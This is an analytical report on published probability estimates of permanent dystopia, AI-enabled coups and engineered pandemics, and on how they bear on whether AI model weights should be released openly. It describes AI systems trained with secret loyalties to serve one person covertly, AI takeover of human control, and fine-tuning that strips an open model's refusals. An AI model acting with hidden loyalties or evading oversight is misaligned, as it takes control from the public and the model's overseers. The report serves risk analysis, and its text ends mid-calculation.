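# Published probability estimates of permanent dystopia and engineered pandemics, and their use in the open-weights debate

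## What do these probabilities measure, and why does the open-weights debate compare them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Closed models stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether the most capable models should be open or closed, and two fears recur in the debate. People who favour open release fear that a few companies or governments will end up with all the powerful AI, and that someone will use it to take power and keep it. People who oppose open release fear that a freely available model will help somebody cause a pandemic with a modified pathogen. Both sides cite probability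 estimates, which come from a philosopher's book, a careers charity, surveys and forecasting contests, and these estimates seldom measure the same thing.

### What releasing the weights changes

The developer of a closed model keeps some control over what people do with it. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. A downloaded model runs without those filters, and nobody can revoke access to it. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo this. One skilled team can then republish the stripped version for people with no skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this route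 as more important than what any single class of user could do alone. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Release is therefore irreversible, while the developer of a closed model can still choose to release it later.

In return, the public gets wider access, with cheaper research, local control of data, outside scrutiny of the model, and more competition. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists wide sharing of the best AI capabilities, "whenever this is safe", among the ways to stop a small group from getting control of everything. In the same article, 80,000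 Hours concedes that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. People compare the two sets of probabilities because a single decision may lower one risk and raise the other.

It is unclear how much publishing weights lowers the risk of permanent dystopia. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But his main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls the publication of weights irrelevant to that danger. A government with a private lead keeps it when someone else publishes a weaker model, and even a short lead may be enough. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global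 AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Whether a rival half a year behind can restrain a would-be dictator depends on how fast the dictator can move.

Hardware matters too. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of them is mostly a worry about well-resourced actors. By the same reasoning, the power that such a release spreads goes mostly to well-resourced actors. (Neither side is disinterested here. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open ones.)

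Developers can also release a model in stages, first letting vetted researchers test it, then offering it through an interface, and publishing the weights last or never. Z.AI roughly followed this path with GLM-5.3 in 2026, publishing the weights only after its safety evaluations. That September, Anthropic still argued that the freely downloadable model posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Staged release gives developers time to test a model, but once the weights are public, anyone can download them, just as if there had been no stages.

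### The outcomes people put numbers on

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such events into three forms. The first is extinction, for instance from an asteroid strike that leaves no survivors. In the second, unrecoverable collapse, people survive but can never rebuild civilisation. Ord's example, in an interview with Andy Fitch, is a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that humans remain foragers forever. In the third, unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that humanity cannot escape, such as a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world and enslaves its people.

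Lock-in is the step that makes such a regime permanent, or nearly so. Many past regimes ended when their dictators died, but a government run by AI systems could in principle keep applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would also have little effect on it.

An AI-enabled power grab differs from an AI takeover in who ends up in control. In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. For example, a head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey the leader instead of the law, and then use them in a coup. In a takeover, the AI systems themselves end up in control, as they would if those military systems stopped obeying any human.

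An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately modified or constructed, whether someone releases it on purpose or it escapes from a laboratory. Some surveys use a wider category, the human-caused epidemic, which covers any epidemic that people start and that kills more than a stated number of people.

These events vary enormously in severity, and much confusion in the debate comes from switching between levels of severity. A coup in one country is a power grab even if the regime doesn't outlast its leader. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today takes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one government might still be far from controlling the future. An engineered pandemic could kill ten million people without much changing humanity's long-term prospects. Comparing the probability of a coup with that of human extinction by disease, or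 the probability of eternal tyranny with that of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, therefore gives very little indication of which risk is worse.

### Four ways of making a number

These probabilities are what Ord calls evidential probabilities, degrees of belief based on the best available evidence and some conjecture. Nobody can calculate them from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Ord told Fitch that to estimate a one per cent chance by experiment you might want a thousand trials and about ten occurrences, and for existential catastrophe there are no past cases. People form these degrees of belief in four main ways.

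The simplest kind of estimate is one person's judgement. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, a figure discussed in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *#72*, and the chance from engineered pandemics alone at 1 in 30. A careful individual can consider many kinds of evidence, apply one set of definitions throughout and keep the figures consistent. That makes the ranking of risks within Ord's list more informative than any single entry. But an outsider cannot check how he got from the evidence to the number, and another well-read person might give a number ten times lower without making any identifiable mistake.

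A decomposition estimate shows more of the reasoning. The estimator splits the outcome into successive steps, guesses the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. In an article on stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours reasons that a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, then dominate much of the world, then entrench itself, and estimates the risk at below 1% over roughly the next century. It invites readers to substitute their own guesses. But errors multiply too. For illustration, three steps at 40%, 20% and 5% give 0.4%, while doubling each probability gives 3.2%, eight times as much. The calculation also misses any route to the outcome that bypasses one of the steps, so the estimator has to add such routes separately.

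Expert surveys collect many judgements instead of one, so they show how widely opinion in a field varies and, if repeated, whether it is changing. They also reflect any biases the respondents share. The best-known early example is an informal 2008 survey of global catastrophic risk researchers. MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, suspected that it had shaped the views of most readers interested in the subject, as well as his own choice of career. It had 13 participants. The organisers did not correct for who chose to respond or train respondents to match their stated confidence to their accuracy. People who study catastrophe for a living are also likely to be more worried about it than average. Formal expert elicitation, in which specialists give numerical judgements by a set procedure, reduces some of these problems but cannot make up for the missing data.

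Survey estimates can also depend heavily on wording. In one survey reported by 80,000 Hours, two questions that look nearly equivalent produced answers 69 years apart. Top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116.

A forecasting tournament adds a record of past accuracy. Participants put probabilities on many questions, often exchange arguments and revise, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Those with the best records are called superforecasters. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. This rewards honesty and penalises overconfidence on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but it is much less useful for rare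 events. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference is negligible next to the scores for ordinary questions, even though the first forecaster thought the event ten times as likely. For extinction by 2100, the organisers have no result to score, so they have to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to century-long ones. As MichaelA observes, the evidence on long-range forecasting of any kind is thin.

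### Reading a published figure

A group's probability estimates can be summarized by their median or their mean. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 30%. The median, the middle answer, is 0.5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 6.3%, nearly all of it due to the forecaster who answered 30%. The median better describes what a typical member of the group believes, but a decision-maker who trusted all five equally would have reason to use the mean, because it gives each forecast equal weight. For low-probability catastrophes the two can differ tenfold or more, so comparing the median from one study with the mean from another can suggest a difference between two risks even if the respondents thought them equally likely.

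A conditional estimate is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. In its article on stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours gives a would-be permanent dictator a 5% chance of success, assuming that success is possible and that someone tries. The unconditional figure, which also accounts for how likely those assumptions are to hold, is the "below 1%" mentioned above. Quoting the 5% as the risk of permanent tyranny would therefore overstate the article's estimate more than fivefold. Forecasts of what happens if AI reaches a certain level of ability are easy to misquote in the same way.

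Time spans differ as well: some figures cover a single year and others a century or more. A probability p over T years converts to a yearly rate a by the formula

a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

If an event has the same probability a every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − a, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − a)^T. That equals 1 − p, where p is the probability of the event over the whole period, so a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). Ord's 1 in 6 over a hundred years then comes to about 0.18% a year, or 1 in 550. Dividing 1 in 6 by 100 gives 0.17%, which is close enough here, but the gap between the two methods widens as p grows.

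The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which hardly anyone in this debate believes. Ord describes the present to Fitch as a walk along a narrow ledge, the most dangerous stretch humanity will ever cross, so on his account the danger should fall once people are past it. Risks from AI depend on capabilities that change within months. The yearly rate is therefore useful for putting two figures into the same unit, but it is a poor guide to the danger in any particular year. For pandemics, p is the chance of at least one, and there could be several.

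The distinction between total and marginal risk matters most for release decisions. Total risk is the probability of an outcome from all causes, and marginal risk is the change in that probability caused by one decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the marginal risk of an open release as the amount by which it raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that only repeats what is already easy to get elsewhere adds almost no marginal risk, however dangerous the subject. Tse and colleagues accept this approach but complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with this baseline of existing technology. The baseline also shifts as new models are released. If twenty releases each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, each may look acceptable compared with the one before,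 but together they add a full percentage point.

Defenders of open weights claim that a release lowers the risk of power grabs. To judge whether that reduction outweighs the increase in pandemic risk, one would need the size of both changes and some view of how bad each outcome would be. Ord's 1 in 6, his 1 in 30 and the figure below 1% for stable totalitarianism are all estimates of total risk, not of how much a release would change it.

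## How likely do researchers think a permanent worldwide dystopia is?

Only a handful of people have estimated the probability of a permanent worldwide dystopia, and their estimates range from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 20. The lowest and highest estimates are for different events over different periods, and the person who made the lowest one later raised it a hundredfold.

### Caplan's thousand-year estimate

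The 1 in 20 estimate comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake how people think and behave through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Ordinary authoritarian governments have historically been quite durable, but the main totalitarian ones were not. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that this was an accident rather than the result of something inherent in the system, though there are very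 few cases to go on (he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point).

Caplan's evidence is the way these regimes ended. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good. New leaders, rather than hardship, brought the system down, because they were no longer willing to do what was needed to keep it going. He thinks they lost faith largely because there were freer and richer countries nearby, which senior officials were the most likely to see first-hand.

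A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow ideas from abroad, and it eventually falls so far behind that its rivals could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. Its officials would have no better country to compare their own with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anybody. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian blocs, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the world was in the twentieth century.

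He therefore argues that better surveillance, one of the things people fear most, would do little to make a totalitarian regime last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its population in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party. So he worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out, and about life extension, which could postpone succession indefinitely.

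His conditional estimates follow from this account. His 5% drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Genetic screening changes his estimate much less. If screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the probability at 3% if parents remain free to decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

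One can work backwards from these numbers to the chance of a world government. The overall probability must equal the average of the conditional ones, each weighted by how likely its condition is. Let q be the chance that the number of countries falls to one, and suppose that every other future carries only the 0.1% risk. Then

0.05 = 0.25q + 0.001(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 20%. If the futures in between, where countries merge into a few large blocs, carry more risk than 0.1%, q must be lower still. So Caplan's figures imply at most a 20% chance of a single world government in the next thousand years. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he writes that over a few centuries one "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means more than half, his 25% alone would push the total above 12.5%. Caplan admits to guesswork and says he offers numbers to make disagreements clearer, so a mismatch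 is no great embarrassment. Still, his own argument would support a figure more than twice as high as the one everybody quotes.

Caplan's estimate also gives very little weight to AI. In a summary of his argument published by Econlib (2005), the political danger is movement towards world government. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replies in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country to make the breakthrough could keep its monopoly for long enough. Today's argument for open weights depends on a similar assumption, that powerful AI will spread before anyone can use it to dominate. Someone who doubts that it will spread in time should think Caplan's 5% is too low.

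Caplan's event also differs from unrecoverable dystopia because a thousand years is not forever. In passages of *The Precipice* quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord says that a dystopia need not last millions of years to count as an existential catastrophe, but that if people come out of it with their prospects intact, it was only "a dark age in our story". A thousand-year tyranny could be either. Hilton (2022), who wrote that version of the article, describes Caplan's figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and objects that the true risk is much lower because most long-lasting regimes won't be perpetual. That is a fair point about perpetual regimes, but Caplan had not claimed that the regime in his estimate would be perpetual.

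In an August 2008 post on his Econlib blog, Caplan repeated the 5% estimate and said the danger was probably more likely than most people think, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. These views are reasonably compatible because the 5% covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, and his figure for this century would presumably be lower because he expects any world government to take centuries to form.

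Caplan worries that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to build a world government. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether readers would rather give up sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because a world government might bring only minor gains, and if it became totalitarian, no free country would be left to provide a way out. He concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His argument complicates any comparison between dystopia and engineered pandemics, because it implies that fear of pandemics makes dystopia more likely.

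### Where dystopia sits in Ord's table

Ord discusses dystopia at some length in *The Precipice*, but the table of estimates in the book gives it no row of its own. Michael Aird, the "MichaelA" who compiled the database of risk estimates mentioned earlier, found it inside a row called "other anthropogenic risks", meaning other risks that people create. Ord gives the whole row a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), it covers five things:

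- dystopian scenarios
- nanotechnology
- microbes brought back from other planets
- aliens
- "our most radical scientific experiments"

The 2% is therefore an upper limit for dystopia. An equal split would give each of the five items 0.4%, so at least one must be about that high, which is four times the 0.1% Ord gives nuclear war. Aird infers that some of the five must worry Ord far more than nuclear war or climate change does, and tentatively suggests dystopia and nanotechnology. That seems reasonable, since aliens are unlikely to account for most of the 2%, but Ord hasn't published the split. Ord also says that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the total anywhere from about 0.7% to 6%. Aird thinks even that range is surprisingly narrow for this subject.

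The ceiling may also be too low, because Ord may have counted some dystopias under "unaligned AI", which has a separate row at 1 in 10. He mostly describes AI systems seizing control for themselves, but he also mentions deliberate misuse of very powerful AI as a threat, and Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes it. If it does, a dictator who uses AI to rule permanently might belong in that row. In an interview quoted in Aird's database (2020), Ord splits the 1 in 10 into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. This sounds like AI takeover, but most people would not be in charge of their future under a dictator with AI either.

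If the other row does not include AI misuse, Ord must consider dystopia less likely than an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, because the 1 in 50 covers more than dystopia and is still smaller than his 1 in 30 for pandemics. The table does not show how much less likely. It would therefore be wrong to quote "2%" as his probability of dystopia.

In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong listed "future bad global governance" among the major threats to civilisation but declined to estimate its probability. For most of the other threats, they estimated the chance of "infinite impact" within a hundred years, meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that all human life ends. They believed that nobody could quantify the chance of bad governance reaching that threshold, according to a passage from Beard and colleagues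 that Aird reproduces. They did, however, put 0.5% on a category called "an uncertain risk", which includes physics experiments and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

The definition may be part of their difficulty. Under a stable tyranny, people stay alive and the power stations keep running. This is neither collapse nor extinction, so such a regime would meet the threshold only if it went on to destroy civilisation in some other way.

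### Clare's two calculations

The 80,000 Hours estimate of "below 1%" comes from Stephen Clare, whose article replaced Hilton's under the same title. Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024) originally multiplied 10%, 3% and 1% to get 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours updated the article in response to feedback, and it now multiplies 25%, 25% and 5% to get 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

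| Step | First version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone, at some point, invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals: 10% | Future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible to entrench a regime: 25% | × 2.5 |
| 2 | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it turns totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to entrench its rule with the technology: 25% | × 8.3 |
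| 3 | That state manages to use advanced AI to entrench its rule perpetually: 1% | The leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds in entrenching its rule: 5% | × 5 |
| Result | 0.003% | 0.3% | about × 100 |

The estimate for the second step rose the most, from 3% to 25%, but its definition also widened the most. In the first version, a totalitarian state had to win the race to build the AI system, or the winner had to become totalitarian. Readers objected that 1 in 30,000 was far too low. One asked whether the regime needed a decisive lead in AI at the outset, and whether it might begin as a democracy or a company. The revised version includes any leader or group and doesn't require them to build the system first. Clare's opinion about the original, narrower event may therefore not have changed.

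The first and third steps are harder to compare individually because Clare swapped some of their contents. Gaining a decisive edge moved from step one to step three, while whether technology can make a regime permanent was part of step three and is now step one. Together, the two steps cover roughly the same ground in both versions, so it makes more sense to compare their product, which rose from 0.1% to 1.25%. The change of definition doesn't easily explain this 12.5-fold increase. The first version was also about an invention "at some point", while the revised one covers roughly the next century, and this shorter period should have lowered the result.

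(There is a trap for anyone quoting from memory. The first two steps of the original calculation also multiply to 0.3%, but that was the chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power, before Clare asked whether it could last.)

In the 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%" and noted that others had gone as high as 5%. His original and revised estimates both fit "much less than 1%", so readers who see only the summary would miss the hundredfold change between them. The comparison with 5% is also misleading if it refers to Caplan, whose estimate covers a period ten times as long. Spread evenly, Caplan's 5% is 0.5% a century, close to Clare's revised 0.3%. But Caplan is thinking mainly of countries that merge peacefully and later become dystopian, and Clare mainly of rulers with advanced AI, so someone persuaded by both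 would have to add at least part of one figure to the other.

Clare's argument for a low estimate depends mostly on the third step. No state has come close to the necessary dominance. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people. No oppressive regime has stayed unchanged for much more than a century. Anyone trying to establish a permanent dictatorship would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce opponents, and then prevent every later social or technical change that might weaken the regime's control. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop them. 80,000 Hours suggests that some of NATO's military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, might count as effort to prevent such a regime.

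But the 0.3% estimate is low partly because Clare expects people to resist, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason not to. AI would also change the obstacles that dictators have faced in the past. Past dictators needed soldiers, who could refuse orders, but an AI system ruling in a dead dictator's name could command the army itself. Clare suggests that many copies and error-correcting software could keep the system's goals constant. Whether they would do so for millennia is an engineering question that can't be settled with historical evidence, and a reader's view on it could greatly raise or lower the probability they assign to the third step.

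### A regime that holds only part of the future

David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann about long-term risks from malevolent leaders, replied to Clare's first version. He agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. He thought it considerably more likely, "perhaps even more than 1%", that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a non-trivial part of it and cause enormous suffering there indefinitely. One percent is over three hundred times Clare's original figure and more than three times the revised one.

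Althaus doubts that the rest of the world would unite against such a regime. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and as he thinks Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela and North Korea do now. He guesses that autocratic governments control 20 to 25% of the world economy. A naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future, unless they reform. How long that division lasted would depend on whether attack or defence has the military advantage, and on how much other countries would sacrifice to help people living under tyranny elsewhere. He also worries that religious or political fanatics would use advanced AI to make the world fit their beliefs rather than to find out whether those beliefs are true.

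The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, and Caplan points out that many authoritarian governments provide their citizens with reasonable prosperity. Althaus accepts that some of these regimes might cause fairly little suffering. A quarter of the world economy is therefore a generous starting point for the share that might end up under permanent terror. But his conclusion holds even if only a small fraction of that quarter does, and the event he describes is clearly easier to bring about than world domination.

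Clare doesn't really disagree. In the revised article, he lists "one country is lost" among the routes to stable totalitarianism, and says that taking over a powerful country and staying in power there may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But his arithmetic may not include this route, because his third step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a government may not need if it only wants to repress its own population forever. If the calculation leaves such cases out, 0.3% is the chance he gives to something close to world domination, and the total for all the routes in the article should be higher. The single-country route could start with a coup, for which Tom Davidson has published a separate estimate.

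According to 80,000 Hours, a dictator in one country could buy, copy or steal the technology from elsewhere instead of inventing it. Publishing a model's weights may stop one country from getting far ahead of the others, which helps against world domination and is the benefit defenders of open weights usually have in mind. It would also let the dictator get the model without stealing it. Citizens and neighbouring countries would get the same model, which could help them organise against the dictator, but the dictator would still control the army and the police.

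### How few estimates there are

Aird's database shows how little work has gone into estimating the risk of permanent dystopia. In the copy dated 20 May 2020, the main sheet has nine estimates of existential-level risk from AI and nine for biological risks, but no category for dystopia. The nearest entry is Ord's "other anthropogenic risks", which is listed under both nanotechnology and miscellaneous. Caplan's chapter was missing, although it had been in print for twelve years. Later versions of the database include his four conditional figures.

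Many of the entries could not have measured the risk of dystopia. The 2008 survey of catastrophic-risk researchers, for instance, gave figures for human extinction from AI, nanotechnology, war and disease.

The eighteen estimates are not all independent either. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked to one another at length, and that it is often hard to be sure exactly what they were estimating. A longer list did not bring agreement, since the AI estimates given as a single number in the 2020 copy range from 0.05% to 50%. The published figures for dystopia look closer together, at least excluding Clare's first attempt, but this may only be because so few people have tried to estimate it. Aird last updated the database on 1 May 2023, more than a year before Clare's calculations appeared.

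## How likely do researchers think an AI-enabled seizure of power is?

A coup is easier to bring about than a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and the published estimates for it are much higher. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance of one in the United States over the next 30 years at about 10%. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner that the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, includes a range of 2% to 20% for a different event, the head of an AI company becoming dictator. Both figures were presented as guesses.

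### Davidson's 10%

Davidson gave his estimate in a 2025 interview with Gus Docker for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. In the transcript, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Docker chooses the period, asking about "the next, you know, 30 years, say". Davidson guesses "10% or something", thinking of the United States. He says he would put it at around 2% if he ignored AI and went only by existing political trends.

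The difference of eight percentage points is roughly how much he thinks AI adds to the risk. It can't be used as the marginal risk of releasing a model, because it compares a world with AI to one without it, and no developer can choose between the two.

Davidson thinks the danger will probably arise and be settled within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. If the eight extra percentage points all fell within four years, they would add about 2 points of risk a year, compared with about 0.35% a year if the full 10% were spread evenly over 30 years. Afterwards the added risk could almost disappear, provided the AI systems that by then ran the government and the army refused to help anyone seize power.

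Davidson has not given a five-year figure. When Docker asked for one, he called the question "really tough" and said only that there was a risk. He sees a risk that soon only because AI might take over AI research, which could give a few people superintelligent systems by the fourth year and leave them the fifth to use them. Readers could easily think he had given a figure, because the page for the original episode, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), lists a chapter on his "risk estimates for the next 5 and 30 years".

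Davidson explained his reasoning more fully to Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He again said 10% for the United States, but without specifying a time period, and called the number "very made up". He considers some of the necessary conditions fairly likely, such as very few companies developing superintelligent AI, with few effective checks on their chief executives. He is less sure that anyone would take an egregious step before society had put safeguards in place, or that the plan would then work, and suggested 40% for each.

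Multiplied together, they give 16%. He didn't give a combined probability for the conditions he considers likely, but it would have to be about 63% to bring the result down to 10%. He then noted that his estimate should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from an AI company or from the head of state and he might need to add the two probabilities. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 19%.

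The two main routes Davidson counts are executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their own power, and corporate coups, in which the people who control a company's AI use it to take over the state. Coups by generals are the most familiar kind, and he told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly not in mature democracies. He thinks the risk of an executive coup is very large in Russia and China, where the leader starts from a strong position, but he gives no number for either country. The chance of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world must therefore be higher than 10%, perhaps much higher.

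It may also be hard to tell whether a coup has happened. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state over many years, and he admits that the point at which such a process becomes a coup is fuzzy. Two forecasters could expect the same events in Washington and still give different probabilities, because only one of them would count those events as a coup.

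### What the coup estimates depend on

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems openly obey the leader of an institution, such as a president, instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to work for everyone but covertly serve one person or a small group.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people control AI that is far more capable than anyone else's.

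The chance of an executive coup depends mostly on singular loyalty. A president could argue in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson thinks winning this argument might be enough, even without exclusive access to better AI. He is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without singular loyalty. The military would not have to be fully automated. 80,000 Hours notes that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and that small forces can succeed when the rest of the army believes they have already won. It also cites a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Unlike the 10% estimate, that forecast can be checked soon.

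An AI company has exclusive access from the start because it builds the systems. But it has no authority over the army, so it would need secret loyalties, which are technically harder. A new test developed years later might reveal them. Armed forces also use many specialised systems from different suppliers, and Davidson told Filan that keeping hidden control of them all might be impossible.

Publishing a model's weights mainly reduces exclusive access. One indicator Davidson would watch is the gap between the leading companies and open-source models. But open weights do little about singular loyalty, because a government chooses the software that runs on its weapons, even if citizens have equally good models. How much open release could lower the 10% therefore depends on how much of that risk comes from companies rather than presidents, and Davidson hasn't estimated the two separately.

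### A company chief as dictator

Members of the AI Futures Project's team guess there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world. The range is the spread of their individual guesses, not the error margin of one calculation. It has no time limit and assumes that AI systems do not take over first. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10% chance, as Davidson does, would therefore put the overall chance at 1.8% to 18%, and someone who gives it 50% would put it at 1% to 10%. The range covers only a lone chief executive, and Kastner says the probability is larger if small groups are included.

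This range includes Davidson's 10%, but neither event contains the other. Davidson counts seizures of power by presidents and requires a takeover of only the United States, while Kastner excludes presidents and requires a takeover of the whole world. Anyone who accepts the 20% estimate should assign a higher probability to AI-enabled seizures of power in general.

Kastner's scenario assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the goals they want, that checking a system's goals remains difficult, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner acknowledges that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it's hard to be sure of instilling a goal that nobody can check. The chief executive would struggle to tell an AI that is loyal to him from one that is using him, and Kastner hopes this will deter people from trying to seize power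 this way.

The dictator in the scenario becomes the power behind an elected president without staging an open coup, and the country stays peaceful and gets richer. Kastner adds that the outcome could be much worse, such as a police state or even genocide. Still, anyone who reads the 2% to 20% as the probability of a dystopia is counting some futures in which most people live comfortably under a ruler they can't remove.

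Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write some of Kastner's scenario, is sceptical of corporate coups. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he says he can't construct a coherent scenario for one. The chief executive would need help from the alignment and security staff, whose jobs include noticing unauthorised changes to the AI. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because too many people have to join in. He finds a government coup scarier, but thinks the American public would have many chances to find out and stop it.

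This objection is strong if people still do most of the work inside AI companies when an opportunity to seize power arises. In Kastner's scenario, AI systems already do most of the research, so the chief executive needs only a few compliant employees. Davidson makes the same point about armies and governments. A leader still depends on people as long as AI only assists them, and the risk jumps once AI can replace them entirely. Someone who expects companies to keep large human staffs until after AI becomes extremely powerful should give a figure near the bottom of the range or below it.

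If the first AI systems that humanity could no longer stop don't wipe people out, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. That figure covers partly misaligned AI, regimes with abhorrent values, bioweapons that kill everyone and nuclear war, and he doesn't say how much of it comes from dictatorship. He also expects most successful coups to turn out fine, because a dictator whose position was completely secure would have no reason to be brutal except sadism.

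A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thinks it unlikely that any company chief would come to rule the world without secretly loyal AI, and guesses that subtle political manipulation by such an AI would multiply the odds by at most ten. For example, odds of one to a thousand would rise to no more than one to a hundred. The commenter has low confidence in this guess and admits that shifting political power this way may be much easier than it seems.

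### From one country to the whole world

Davidson's 10% is for the first step towards a permanent world dictatorship. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, and then use its wealth, its armed forces and its lead in AI against everybody else. He cites a comparison by Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about explosive economic growth. The British Empire's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has about 25%. If AI made its output grow eight times as much as everyone else's, its share would be

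(8 × 25) / (8 × 25 + 75) ≈ 73%

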